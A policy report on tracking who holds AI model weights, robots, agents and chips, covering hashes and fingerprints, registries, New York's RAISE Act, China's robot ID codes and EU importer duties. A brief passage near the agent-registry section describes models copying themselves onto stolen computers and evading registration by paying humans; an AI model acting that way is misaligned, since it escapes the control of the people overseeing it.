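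Deletion is even harder to verify. An inspector can test whether a host has the weights by sending a random number and asking for a calculation that combines the two, which the host cannot do without the weights. No similar test can show that a host has deleted its copy, because the host can keep the file on a disconnected drive and decline to answer.

Developers could make leaks easier to trace by giving each host a copy with slightly different weights. The differences would barely affect the model's answers, and developers could match a leaked copy to the host that received it. But hosts could find the differences by comparing their copies, and compressing the weights would erase crude ones.

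### Hashes and fingerprints

A hash is a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and the chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is negligible. A register can therefore identify a model by its hash without storing the weights, and the hash reveals nothing useful about them.

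The method fails as soon as anyone alters the file, because changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash. Fine-tuning can change billions of the model's weights. Compression often stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the 200-gigabyte file to about 50 gigabytes, and the smaller model may work nearly as well. Even converting the file to another format changes the hash, so a company that had done nothing wrong could have a model that no longer matched its entry.

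Some modified copies would still match the register. Many people fine-tune a model by leaving the original weights as they are and saving their changes in a small separate file, so the hash of the original weights stays the same. A register could also store a separate hash for each layer, so that a copy with a few altered layers would match on the others. This would help with ordinary users, but a thief who knew about the register would change every layer.

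Fingerprinting relies on traits that survive such changes. The most direct way is to compare the weights themselves. If a and b are two models' weights written out as long lists in the same order, their similarity s is:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result, s, is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so s stays near 1, whereas two models trained from different random starting weights usually score near 0. A knowledgeable thief can defeat this test by reordering the neurons in a layer together with their connections, which scrambles the list without changing the model's answers. A more robust method has to compare quantities that reordering does not affect.

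All of this requires the suspect's file. An investigator who can only send questions to a website has to compare answers instead, or try a secret phrase that the developer trained the original model to answer oddly. Further training may erase that reply. A company can also train a new model on an older one's outputs, which may break a contract but is not a custody failure. The new model may then sound very much like the old one even though the company never held the old one's weights, so similar answers can mislead an investigator.

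A fingerprint can miss a real copy or match an unrelated model, and false matches are a serious problem in large searches. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator scans a million models, 20 of which derive from a stolen file. The test catches 95% of real copies and wrongly matches 0.1% of the other models. The scan would find 19 of the 20 copies but also flag about 1,000 unrelated models, so fewer than 2% of its matches would be correct. The same test is far more useful when investigators already suspect a particular company. A match should start an inquiry, but on its own it is a poor reason to revoke a permit to hold weights.

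### What Washington asked developers

The US government briefly asked developers who held their weights. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it believed were developing "dual-use foundation models" (broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks). In a Federal Register (2024) notice that September, it proposed requiring them to report regularly.

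A company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster above a set speed. BIS would then have given the company 30 days to answer questions, including one on "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and one on how the company protected them. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

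BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies crossed the thresholds and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Failure to report could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

This was a light burden for companies of that size, but the resulting records would have fallen well short of a chain of custody. The duty depended on training a model or acquiring a cluster, so a company that bought a finished model, or received a copy from a friendly developer, would not have had to report unless it also crossed one of those thresholds. BIS left the exact questions to later instructions, so it is unclear whether a developer would have had to list every copy or could have named only itself as the owner. The proposed text also did not separately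 require companies to report a theft when it happened.

The proposed rule was still unfinished in November 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, collected its text as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order, and with it the instruction behind the rule, on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Commerce appears never to have completed the rule.

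The obstacle was probably more political than legal. Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act concerns production and cannot be used to restrict AI, but Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious.

Another federal measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Commerce Department moved to drop the rule that May but did not specifically address what would happen to the control on weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Even in force, the rule would have produced records only of exports, not of copies transferred within the United States.

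### A register that buyers check

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose a national register that records models rather than individual copies. Developers would register each frontier model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training computation, data, architecture and test results, the security standards protecting it, and whether its weights are open. The threshold for registration would be set just above the models of 2024, so that developers would not have to register all their older models.

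The proposal leaves out licensing because McKernon and colleagues considered AI safety testing too immature to support it. A government could use the register to gather information and build expertise, then create licences separately if they proved necessary. That order is sensible, but it means that registration would not be evidence of a model's safety, and some buyers would surely assume that it was.

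Developers have reasons to avoid registering, since it takes time and may invite further regulation. The proposal would fine those who don't register a percentage of their annual turnover, but it relies mainly on their customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it. A hospital buying an AI service, for example, would ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would lose the sale. An earlier version by Hadfield and colleagues would have made it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

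Having customers ask for proof of registration could work well for companies that sell openly to other companies. A large customer has lawyers, a purchasing department and little to gain from an unregistered supplier. The check would be much less effective against somebody who stole a model and ran it privately, because no customer would ask for proof. A dishonest seller could also show a genuine registration for one model while supplying another. The buyer sees only the model's answers, so it would need some kind of fingerprint to detect the substitution.

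Registration is also less separate from licensing than it looks. Hadfield and colleagues would strike developers off the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. If using an unregistered model is unlawful, this would end the lawful market for the developer's model, much as withdrawing a licence would. But the developer would lose its registration because of its disclosures, not because an official judged the model too dangerous.

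The main gap for a chain of custody is that the recommended fields for a register entry cover the model and its developer, but not hosts or other holders. A government could add a list of them, but McKernon and colleagues want the register to require as little as possible, and the location of every copy is among the most sensitive information a developer has.

### What New York's filings cover

New York has made registration compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's transparency law. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE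 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline to register. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, as reported in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

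The duty applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement differs from a licence because the company has only to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs, and the registration section gives the office no power to reject a company as unfit.

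The ownership information in the filings is mostly about who owns the company. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only holders of at least 50%. Large publicly traded companies seldom have such a holder, so this part of their filing will often be empty.

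The statute addresses the model itself in one provision, which requires a developer to renew its statement every two years, after any material change to the information in it, and whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Selling a model outright would therefore require a new filing. If the developer kept the model and placed copies with three more cloud companies, ownership would not change, and the statute does not require the developer to name the hosts. The office could require developers to name them without new legislation, because the law lets it decide what else the statement must contain.

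Theft is a more serious omission. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's text, counts stolen weights as such an incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would have no duty to report it on that ground. By the time somebody was hurt, dozens of people might have had the file. A state that wanted to know who held frontier weights would need developers to report every theft, whether or not it had caused injury.

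The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the law covers. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a developer fails to submit a required document, which might include the disclosure statement. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, and being absent from it would probably hurt a well-known company more than the daily fine.

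### Weights that anyone can download

Once a model's weights are openly published, nobody can keep a complete list of who holds them. A website can count downloads, but one person may download a file several times, and another may download it once and share it with many colleagues. Requiring an account would identify some of the people who download the file, but someone would then post a copy on a site that doesn't require one. A register could still record who published the model, when they published it, and the hash of the weights.

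A developer can delay, restrict or withdraw a model only until strangers have its weights. Anyone with the weights can also try to train away the model's built-in safeguards. Commerce's 2024 proposal allowed for this by counting a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. A regulator that wants to influence who holds such a model therefore has to act while there are only a few holders. The three-stage memo also argued for controlling the first release.

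A release control has two large weaknesses. It binds only developers within the government's reach, and a model published abroad is available everywhere on the same day. It also requires deciding which models are too dangerous to publish, and the standards for that decision are still immature. If the threshold is too low, the control blocks useful models and does little for safety.

Supporters of leaving open models outside a custody scheme can argue that publication lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and lets researchers study the weights directly instead of relying on the developer's account. A duty on every downloader to register would burden these users most, since anyone with bad intentions would use an anonymous copy. The resulting list would be long and expensive to maintain, and would omit the people regulators most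 need to identify.

The case against registering downloaders is much stronger than the case against registering publishers. A publisher is easy to identify, has to file only once per model, and usually wants people to know whose model it is. New York's law already requires the largest developers to register before they publish weights, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying, but it does not require the people who download the weights to register. Companies that build products on an open model could use the registered hash to check that their download was genuine, since a tampered copy may contain hidden behaviour.

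Whether a government should also be able to forbid the first release depends on how dangerous the model is. For a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the case for requiring approval is strong, because recording the release afterwards would not recover the copies. For most open models, a register can usefully record little more than the publisher's name.

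## Registering the owners of robots and AI agents

A robot is much easier to register than a file of model weights, which can be copied in minutes. China began numbering its humanoid robots in 2026. Its scheme is the closest thing yet to vehicle registration for AI products, although it seems to track the machines rather than their owners.

### China's identity codes for humanoid robots

A standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the work on a management platform for humanoid robots, which opened in Beijing on May 22, 2026. Each robot is supposed to get a 29-character code that it keeps for life. According to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), the first two characters stand for the country, the next four for the manufacturer and the next six for the model,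 and the last 17 are the robot's serial number. Anyone can scan the code with a phone to find out who made the robot, what model it is and when it was built, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

The leading manufacturers already had their own numbering systems. 陈 (2026) reports in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了* that an official involved told the Global Times that reaching agreement had been harder than the technical work. The committee consulted more than 50 manufacturers and left room in the code for their existing numbers. By the launch, over 28,000 robots of more than 200 models from over 100 companies had codes. Chinese companies shipped more than 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, so a code that Chinese factories apply could eventually be on most humanoids worldwide.

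The standard that came with the platform sets duties for each stage of a robot's life. A manufacturer may not ship a robot without a code, and every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in a product database. If robots have a common defect, the manufacturer must recall them and update their entries. A repair company needs authorisation to replace key parts. It must then link the code to the robot again and retest it, according to 周's report for Xinhua's website, *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). That rule matters because a robot may have its arm, battery and computer replaced until little of the original is left. Before recycling, someone has to wipe the robot's data and remove anything still linked to it. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

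The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a live record of each robot's joint wear, battery condition, precision of movement, maintenance, working environment and software training history. The code is too short to hold all this, so it would have to point to a separate file. The Chinese reports of the launch describe only a technical file with the robot's main parameters. The platform may be moving towards live monitoring, but it is doubtful that all 28,000 robots were sending in joint data in May.

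It is also not entirely clear who runs the platform day to day. The Next Web credits a centre in Hubei province with the launch, while most other reports credit the MIIT committee. A national humanoid robot centre then presented a platform of the same name in Shanghai on June 16, along with plans for a robot "black box" and electronic fences, according to 证券时报's *一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证*.

### A history of the machine, not of its owners

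The duties described in these reports do not include telling the platform when a robot changes owners. The omission makes sense given the committee's aim. Its chairman, Xie Shaofeng, gave the example of an accident in which nobody can tell whether the user made a mistake or the robot was defective. A good maintenance record helps to settle that question even if it does not name previous owners.

Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* reports that the guidelines apply to sellers and users as well as manufacturers, so an entry may well name the robot's first user. But if a warehouse in Wuhan sold its robot to a restaurant after two years, neither would have to report the sale under the duties the press has described, and the entry could go on naming the warehouse until somebody scrapped the robot.

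The lack of an ownership record may not matter much after an ordinary accident, because the robot is still there and its owner is usually nearby. It matters more when the robot has left the scene, or when police find one that nobody claims. In March 2026, a humanoid robot startled passers-by in Macau and police took it away, according to Guangming Daily. The code on such a robot would lead police to the manufacturer in seconds, but they would then have to ask the manufacturer who bought it, and the buyer who had it next.

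### From a voluntary standard to a ministry rule

The rule that Xinhua describes as "no code, no market access" was voluntary at the launch. China had issued only a group standard, a type that industry bodies write and companies need not adopt, and officials were still drafting mandatory standards.

On November 5, MIIT took a large step towards making robot identification codes compulsory by publishing draft measures, as 每日经济新闻's *工信部公开征求《机器人产品标识码管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》意见* (2026) reported. The draft covers all kinds of robots, including industrial and service robots. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) points out that the draft relies on a national standard that is voluntary in itself but becomes binding in practice once a ministry's rule refers to it. The public could comment until December 5.

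Under the draft summarised in 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a manufacturer would request codes from an official platform and mark each robot before it left the factory. The code would have to appear in human-readable and machine-readable forms and in the robot's digital memory, and it would have to be hard to remove. Each year, a company could normally request codes for up to three times its previous year's output, and the platform would cancel any that the company had not reported using by the end of the following January. The limit is probably meant to stop companies from hoarding spare codes or selling them to people who want to make unapproved robots look legitimate.

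The manufacturer would have 20 working days after marking a robot to file its code, so a robot could be in use for several weeks before it appeared in the register. For robots already sold, manufacturers would file the old serial numbers, but chip registers have no equally easy way to cover existing stock.

All these duties fall on manufacturers. The draft's stated aim is to prevent risks "from the supply side", and the summary lists no duty for a buyer or reseller. If MIIT adopts the draft in this form, China will have a fairly complete list of the robots its factories make but will need another source to find out who has them.

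### Number plates, and what happened with drones

The European Parliament had called on the European Commission nine years earlier, in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, to create an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to the categories that needed one. It also suggested compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a compensation fund, with a registration number that would let anyone dealing with a robot look up what the fund covered. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, and the Commission never proposed the register. The Next Web notes that neither the EU AI Act nor US federal law requires each robot to have its own identity.

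Andra Keay, who heads the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, has proposed a robot registry with licence plates and a database of owners and operators. Plates would help people who have just been knocked over by a delivery robot. They have a second or two to read its number, which is too little time to memorise China's 29-character code or scan it as the robot drives away. Six letters and digits would be enough for a plate, since they allow 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. The public would not need to see the owner's name, as long as the police could look it up.

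Drones are the best precedent, because governments already require ordinary people to register them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a register for drones over 250 grams since December 2015. Commercial operators register each drone separately and must update the record within 14 days of selling one. Hobbyists receive one number and put it on every drone they own. This is much less work for them, but the register doesn't record how many drones they have or which ones. A robot register that worked this way would be of little use for tracing a particular machine.

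The FAA also needed clear legal authority to require registration. In May 2017, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists because Congress had barred the agency from making rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December.

People on the ground can't read the number on a flying drone, so the FAA added a rule that most registered drones must broadcast an identifier and their position. It began enforcing the rule in March 2024. Police can in principle match the identifier to an owner, but the GAO found in 2024 that the state and local forces it spoke to knew little about the system. A robot registry would likewise need police who know it exists and can search it from the street.

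Registration is least useful against people who intend to cause trouble. London's Gatwick Airport closed in December 2018 after reports of drones, and police never found out who was responsible. A register would have helped only if they had caught a drone with a genuine registration number on it.

China keeps two kinds of record for drones. The draft production rules, *民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定（征求意见稿）*, would have manufacturers give each drone a unique code and file it with MIIT before sale, while a separate regulation makes owners register under their real names. The robot scheme so far resembles only the manufacturers' record. Owner registration would be familiar to Chinese officials and sensible for robots that work in public places. It is much harder to justify for a vacuum cleaner or a robot that never leaves its owner's factory, so the European Parliament was right to want registration by category.

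### A legal registry for AI agents

A software agent cannot carry a physical registration plate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would tie each agent to one or more identified people or companies. Its very broad definition of an agent includes robots, groups of agents that act together, and any agent that another agent creates, even a copy of itself.

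Existing technical systems give agents identities, which can show that an agent exists and that somebody's computer has given it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised it to act. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". They also consider who owns what an agent produces, and they treat the agent itself as a form of property, so their registry would literally be an ownership register.

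The law can already assign responsibility when an AI system's owner is known. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the passenger in that case knew whose chatbot it was. A parts supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent may have no idea whom to sue if nobody pays. With a registry, the supplier could identify the agent's owner before shipping anything.

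Under the proposal, each registered agent is cryptographically linked to legal terms that software can check. Suppose a chain of garages registers a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per order. The registry confirms that the company exists and issues the agent a credential, a signed digital certificate that others can verify. When the agent orders brake pads, the supplier's software checks the credential, finds the garage chain's name and confirms that the order is within the limit. An order for $50,000 would fail the check. The terms can also refer to the law that applies at the time, so a change in the law would affect the agent's next order.

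### Copies and revoked credentials

The garage chain might run one copy of its agent in the morning and 1,000 by lunchtime. If they all shared one credential, a supplier could still identify the company, but nobody could tell which copy had placed a bad order. A better design would give each copy its own credential, with a record of the agent it came from. A restarted agent could get a new credential under the same registry entry. The company would remain responsible, so the registry would not have to decide whether an agent with a new model and an empty memory was still the same agent.

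If the registry recorded which agent each copy was made from, it could also revoke the credentials of an agent and all its copies at once. If a purchasing agent started ordering parts nobody needed, for example, suppliers would refuse further orders from it and its copies once the registry had cancelled their credentials.

How quickly revocation worked would depend on how often suppliers checked credentials. Suppose, for illustration, that credentials last ten minutes, that suppliers accept any credential that has not expired, and that each of the 1,000 copies places one order a minute. In the worst case, the copies could place 10,000 more orders after the registry revoked their credentials. Ten-second credentials would cut this to about 170 orders, but the registry would have to renew every credential six times a minute and, as with renewable chip keys, an outage would stop honest users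 too. For large payments, suppliers would do better to check with the registry each time.

Blycha and colleagues describe revocation as a "legal kill switch". Cancelling a credential ends the agent's authority but does not by itself stop the program. Somebody still has to shut down the computer it runs on, and the registry would at least show whom to contact.

### Agents that the registry would miss

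The registry would work best where the other party to a transaction, such as a bank or a wholesaler, has something to lose by dealing with someone it cannot identify. Blycha and colleagues want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. They also list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

Many of those participants would be ordinary. Blycha and colleagues believe that agents are now in use inside most organisations without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company cannot register an agent it does not know about. An employee's agent may also use the employee's own browser and password, so a supplier thinks it is dealing with a person and never asks for a credential.

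A valid credential also does not prove that the right program is using it. A thief could copy it, or the garage chain could lend it to somebody else's agent. The registry would still lead to the garage chain, though a shell company would hide the real owner here just as it would in a chip register. If the agent mistakenly deleted the garage chain's own customer records, it might never have contacted an outsider who would check its credential.

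The agents that worry people most are probably the hardest to register. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent that did this on stolen or forgotten computers would have no owner to register it. A strict registry could make it difficult for such an agent to open a bank account or rent a server in its own name, but the agent could still pay a person to do so.

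## Duties and licences for importers and distributors

An importer may be the first business in the supply chain that a national regulator can enforce the rules against. A French regulator can write to a software company in Toronto, and may even fine it, but if the company ignores the letter there may be nothing in France to seize. The company that brought the software into the EU is easier to deal with because it has an address, a bank account and customers it wants to keep there.

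Importers and distributors know who supplied each item and who bought it, so if they keep poor records, the chain of custody breaks there.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of somebody established outside the EU. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who supplies the system in the EU.

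The duties cover high-risk systems in the Act's sense, meaning those put to a listed sensitive use. They do not cover AI chips, or powerful models as such. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the full wording of Articles 23 and 24. The main duties are these:

| | Importer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
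| Checks before supply | The provider has assessed the system, written its technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. The system has a CE marking, a declaration of conformity and instructions. | The system has a CE marking, a declaration and instructions. The provider and importer have given their names and addresses, and the provider has a quality management system. |
| Papers | Keep the declaration, the instructions and any outside assessor's certificate for 10 years. | No fixed period, but show authorities on request how it met its duties. |
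| When to withhold the system | There is sufficient reason to think that it breaks the rules, or that it or its papers are fake. | Information the distributor already has gives reason to think that it breaks the rules. |
| Whom to warn of a dangerous system before supply | The provider, its representative and the authorities. | The provider or the importer. |
| After supply | Cooperate with the authorities. | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, or make sure somebody else does. If it is dangerous, warn the authorities immediately. |

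The provider uses the CE marking to show that a system meets EU requirements and formally states this in the declaration of conformity.

A distributor that finds a dangerous system in its stock has to tell the authorities only if it has already supplied the system to somebody. Otherwise it has to tell only the provider or the importer, either of which may already know and have reasons to keep quiet. The importer's duties have a gap after the sale, since Article 23 does not require it to recall a system that turns out to be faulty. The authorities can still demand action from the importer, but they first have to find out about the problem.

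Neither article requires a trader to keep a list of its customers, which is the most important omission for an ownership record. Under the AI Act, an inspector can therefore ask an importer for a nine-year-old declaration of conformity but may not be able to find out who has the system. The EU's medical devices law already requires importers and distributors to be able to identify the businesses they bought from and supplied, so the idea would be familiar to European regulators.

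### One hiring system, from Toronto to Lyon

Suppose a company in Toronto makes a program that ranks job applicants. A Dublin company imports it in January 2028, a reseller in Munich distributes it, and a hotel chain in Lyon buys it. Ranking applicants is one of the listed uses, so the program is high-risk.

The Toronto company, as provider, first assesses the program itself. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, only biometric systems among the sensitive uses listed in the Act currently involve outside assessors. The provider then writes the technical documentation, signs the declaration and appoints a representative, say in Brussels, with a written mandate. The representative must keep the documentation available for 10 years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. A regulator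 with questions could therefore contact someone in either Brussels or Dublin.

The Dublin importer checks that all these steps have taken place and that the papers match the program. If the declaration covers version 2 but the Toronto supplier has delivered version 4, the importer should hold the program back until the supplier explains the difference. The importer also puts its name and address on the program or the accompanying documents, and keeps its copies of the papers until January 2038.

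None of the listed duties requires the importer to run the program. The Dublin importer has to verify that the Toronto provider carried out an assessment, not that its conclusion was right. A careful importer would therefore catch missing or forged papers but could easily let through a program that ranks people unfairly. This division of work is reasonable because a small importer can't repeat the provider's tests. But with no outside assessor either, the provider, which profits from selling the program, may be the only company that has examined how it behaves.

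If the Dublin company happened to try the program and found that it ranked almost every applicant with a career break at the bottom, it would have to consider whether this was a risk to people's fundamental rights. If so, it would have to warn the Toronto company, the Brussels representative and the authorities.

The Munich company makes its own, shorter checks and sells the program to the hotel chain. Six months later, the chain sends evidence that the program marks down applicants over 50. The company must get the program corrected, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and must warn the authorities immediately if the fault puts people's rights at risk. For software, a recall can mean disabling the program. The company would need to know which customers had it, and would presumably check its invoices to find out.

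Munich could also become the provider itself if it sold the program under its own brand or made a substantial modification, such as retraining it on German hotel applications in a way that Toronto had not planned for and that affected the program's compliance. Munich would also become a provider if it took a general chatbot that nobody had classified as high-risk and sold it as a tool for ranking applicants. In each case Munich would have the provider's duties, including the assessment and the technical documentation.

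The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has explicitly included in this duty handing over enough documentation, describing known failures and giving technical access for testing. A company is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker could probably do this with a sentence in its terms of use, and Munich would then have very little help in assessing a system it did not build.

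### Fines, dates and older systems

An importer or distributor that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, and the 2026 changes extended this to somewhat larger companies. A small importer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, while a distributor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. National authorities may also issue warnings, so the penalties for most breaches will probably be much lower.

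None of this applies yet. Hiring systems were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date also applies to other uses, including education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For systems in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

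Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a provider or importer has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, companies can keep selling other units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. If Dublin had imported its first copy in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could have kept selling that version for years without making the Article 23 checks. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030, but the rule setting that deadline does not mention importers or distributors.

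The exemption may not last long for hiring software, which changes often, but it could last much longer for a machine with fixed software. Unfortunately, the exemption also gives companies a reason to delay improvements that might count as a significant change of design.

The 2026 changes also largely removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the Act. Importers of these robots will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules for importers and distributors. The Commission must add AI safety requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by August 2028.

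The AI Act does not require importers or distributors of high-risk systems to hold a licence. They need no approval to trade in these systems now, and will need none when the rules apply. A regulator will then be able to stop them selling a particular system and fine them for ignoring their duties, but it will have no trading licence to revoke.

### Two American bills

The United States exports advanced AI chips, so concern there has focused on foreign buyers at least as much as foreign makers. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which would have required know-your-customer checks by sellers of advanced chips and by cloud companies that rent out computing power.

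Each seller would have had to record a foreign customer's name, the place where the customer would use the product and, where relevant, the customer's internet address. It would also have had to collect information on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write detailed standards, including how to protect and keep the information and how to report customers who might threaten national security. A company that failed to comply could have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day.

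Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 chips from a seller in California. The seller would look up the company's registration, trace its owners through any holding companies and ask which building the chips were going to. A sensible seller would also check that the building existed and had enough electricity. If the buyer was three months old, with one director and no data centre, the seller would have good reason to report it. Banks ask much the same questions before opening an account for a company.

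S. 5616 required these checks only for foreign persons and treated any company organised under US law as American, which left a large gap. A foreign buyer could have formed a company in Delaware and ordered the chips through it. The bill would not have required the seller to ask who owned that company, even though the question is most useful for such companies.

Sellers would also have made their decisions separately, so a dishonest buyer could have kept trying. If each seller independently had, for example, a 90% chance of recognising a front company, a buyer who approached 20 sellers would have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of fooling at least one. Reports of suspicious customers would have helped only if Commerce quickly warned other sellers. The bill did not require sellers to send Commerce a list of all their customers, so investigators would have had to go from seller to seller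 to reconstruct a chip's history.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 19, 2024, and lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later.

Another U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), mainly covers liability for harm from AI products, but its last part deals with foreign developers. Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to name an agent there to receive court papers. It would have to send the Attorney General the agent's name, address and written acceptance, and report any change within 15 days. The Attorney General would publish a register of agents. A foreign developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country.

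The American agent would only have to accept legal papers for the company, a much smaller job than that of the EU representative, who has to hold technical documents and answer regulators' questions. The bill would also cover far more companies, since its definition of an AI system has no threshold for size, capability or risk, and even a foreign maker of a spelling checker might have to register.

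Developers who want American customers would mostly comply, because naming an agent is cheap. Those who don't care about US law are harder to deal with. The bill lets the Attorney General seek a court order against them, but a developer that has ignored the duty to be reachable by a court may ignore the order too.

The AI LEAD Act's liability rules may therefore do more than its register. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a person harmed by its system could recover from the deployer to the same extent as from the developer. The bill defines the deployer as whoever uses or operates the system. A garage using a foreign pricing program might have to pay for harm caused by the program's defects, and could then try to recover the money from the maker. This would give businesses a strong reason to choose suppliers that a court can reach. The rule would be hard on a small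 business that cannot examine what it buys, and it might not apply to a reseller that passes on copies without operating the program.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse, as S. 5616 did, unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Where traders have needed permission

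Some companies that trade in AI already need a licence because of what the AI is for. Canada requires most importers and distributors of medical devices to hold an establishment licence, and software that looks for tumours on a scan can count as a medical device. Applicants must attest that they have procedures for distribution records, complaints and recalls, and the health department can suspend the licence. These rules apply to medical devices whether or not they contain AI.

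India came close to licensing importers of AI hardware in 2023, when it introduced import authorisations for laptops, tablets and servers, including servers that contain AI chips. It aimed to secure a trustworthy supply and increase domestic manufacturing, so an authorisation was not evidence that the importer could keep the chips from people who would misuse them.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed that problem more directly. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have let exporters send advanced chips to companies based in listed trusted countries without a separate licence for each order. The exporter would first have needed a certificate in which the final owner promised not to pass the chips, without US permission, to a company based outside those countries. The owner also had to promise not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models.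 For large buyers, at a level equal to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, exporters would have had to send the certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Another exception covered companies that manufactured chips or stored them before final delivery. The exporter had to account for the number of chips entering and leaving each site, and update the records at least every six months. These records would have included warehouses, which a list of makers and end users would have missed. But a count is a weak custody record, because it would stay the same if a warehouse worker replaced 50 new chips with 50 broken ones. The records could also be six months old when an inspector needed them.

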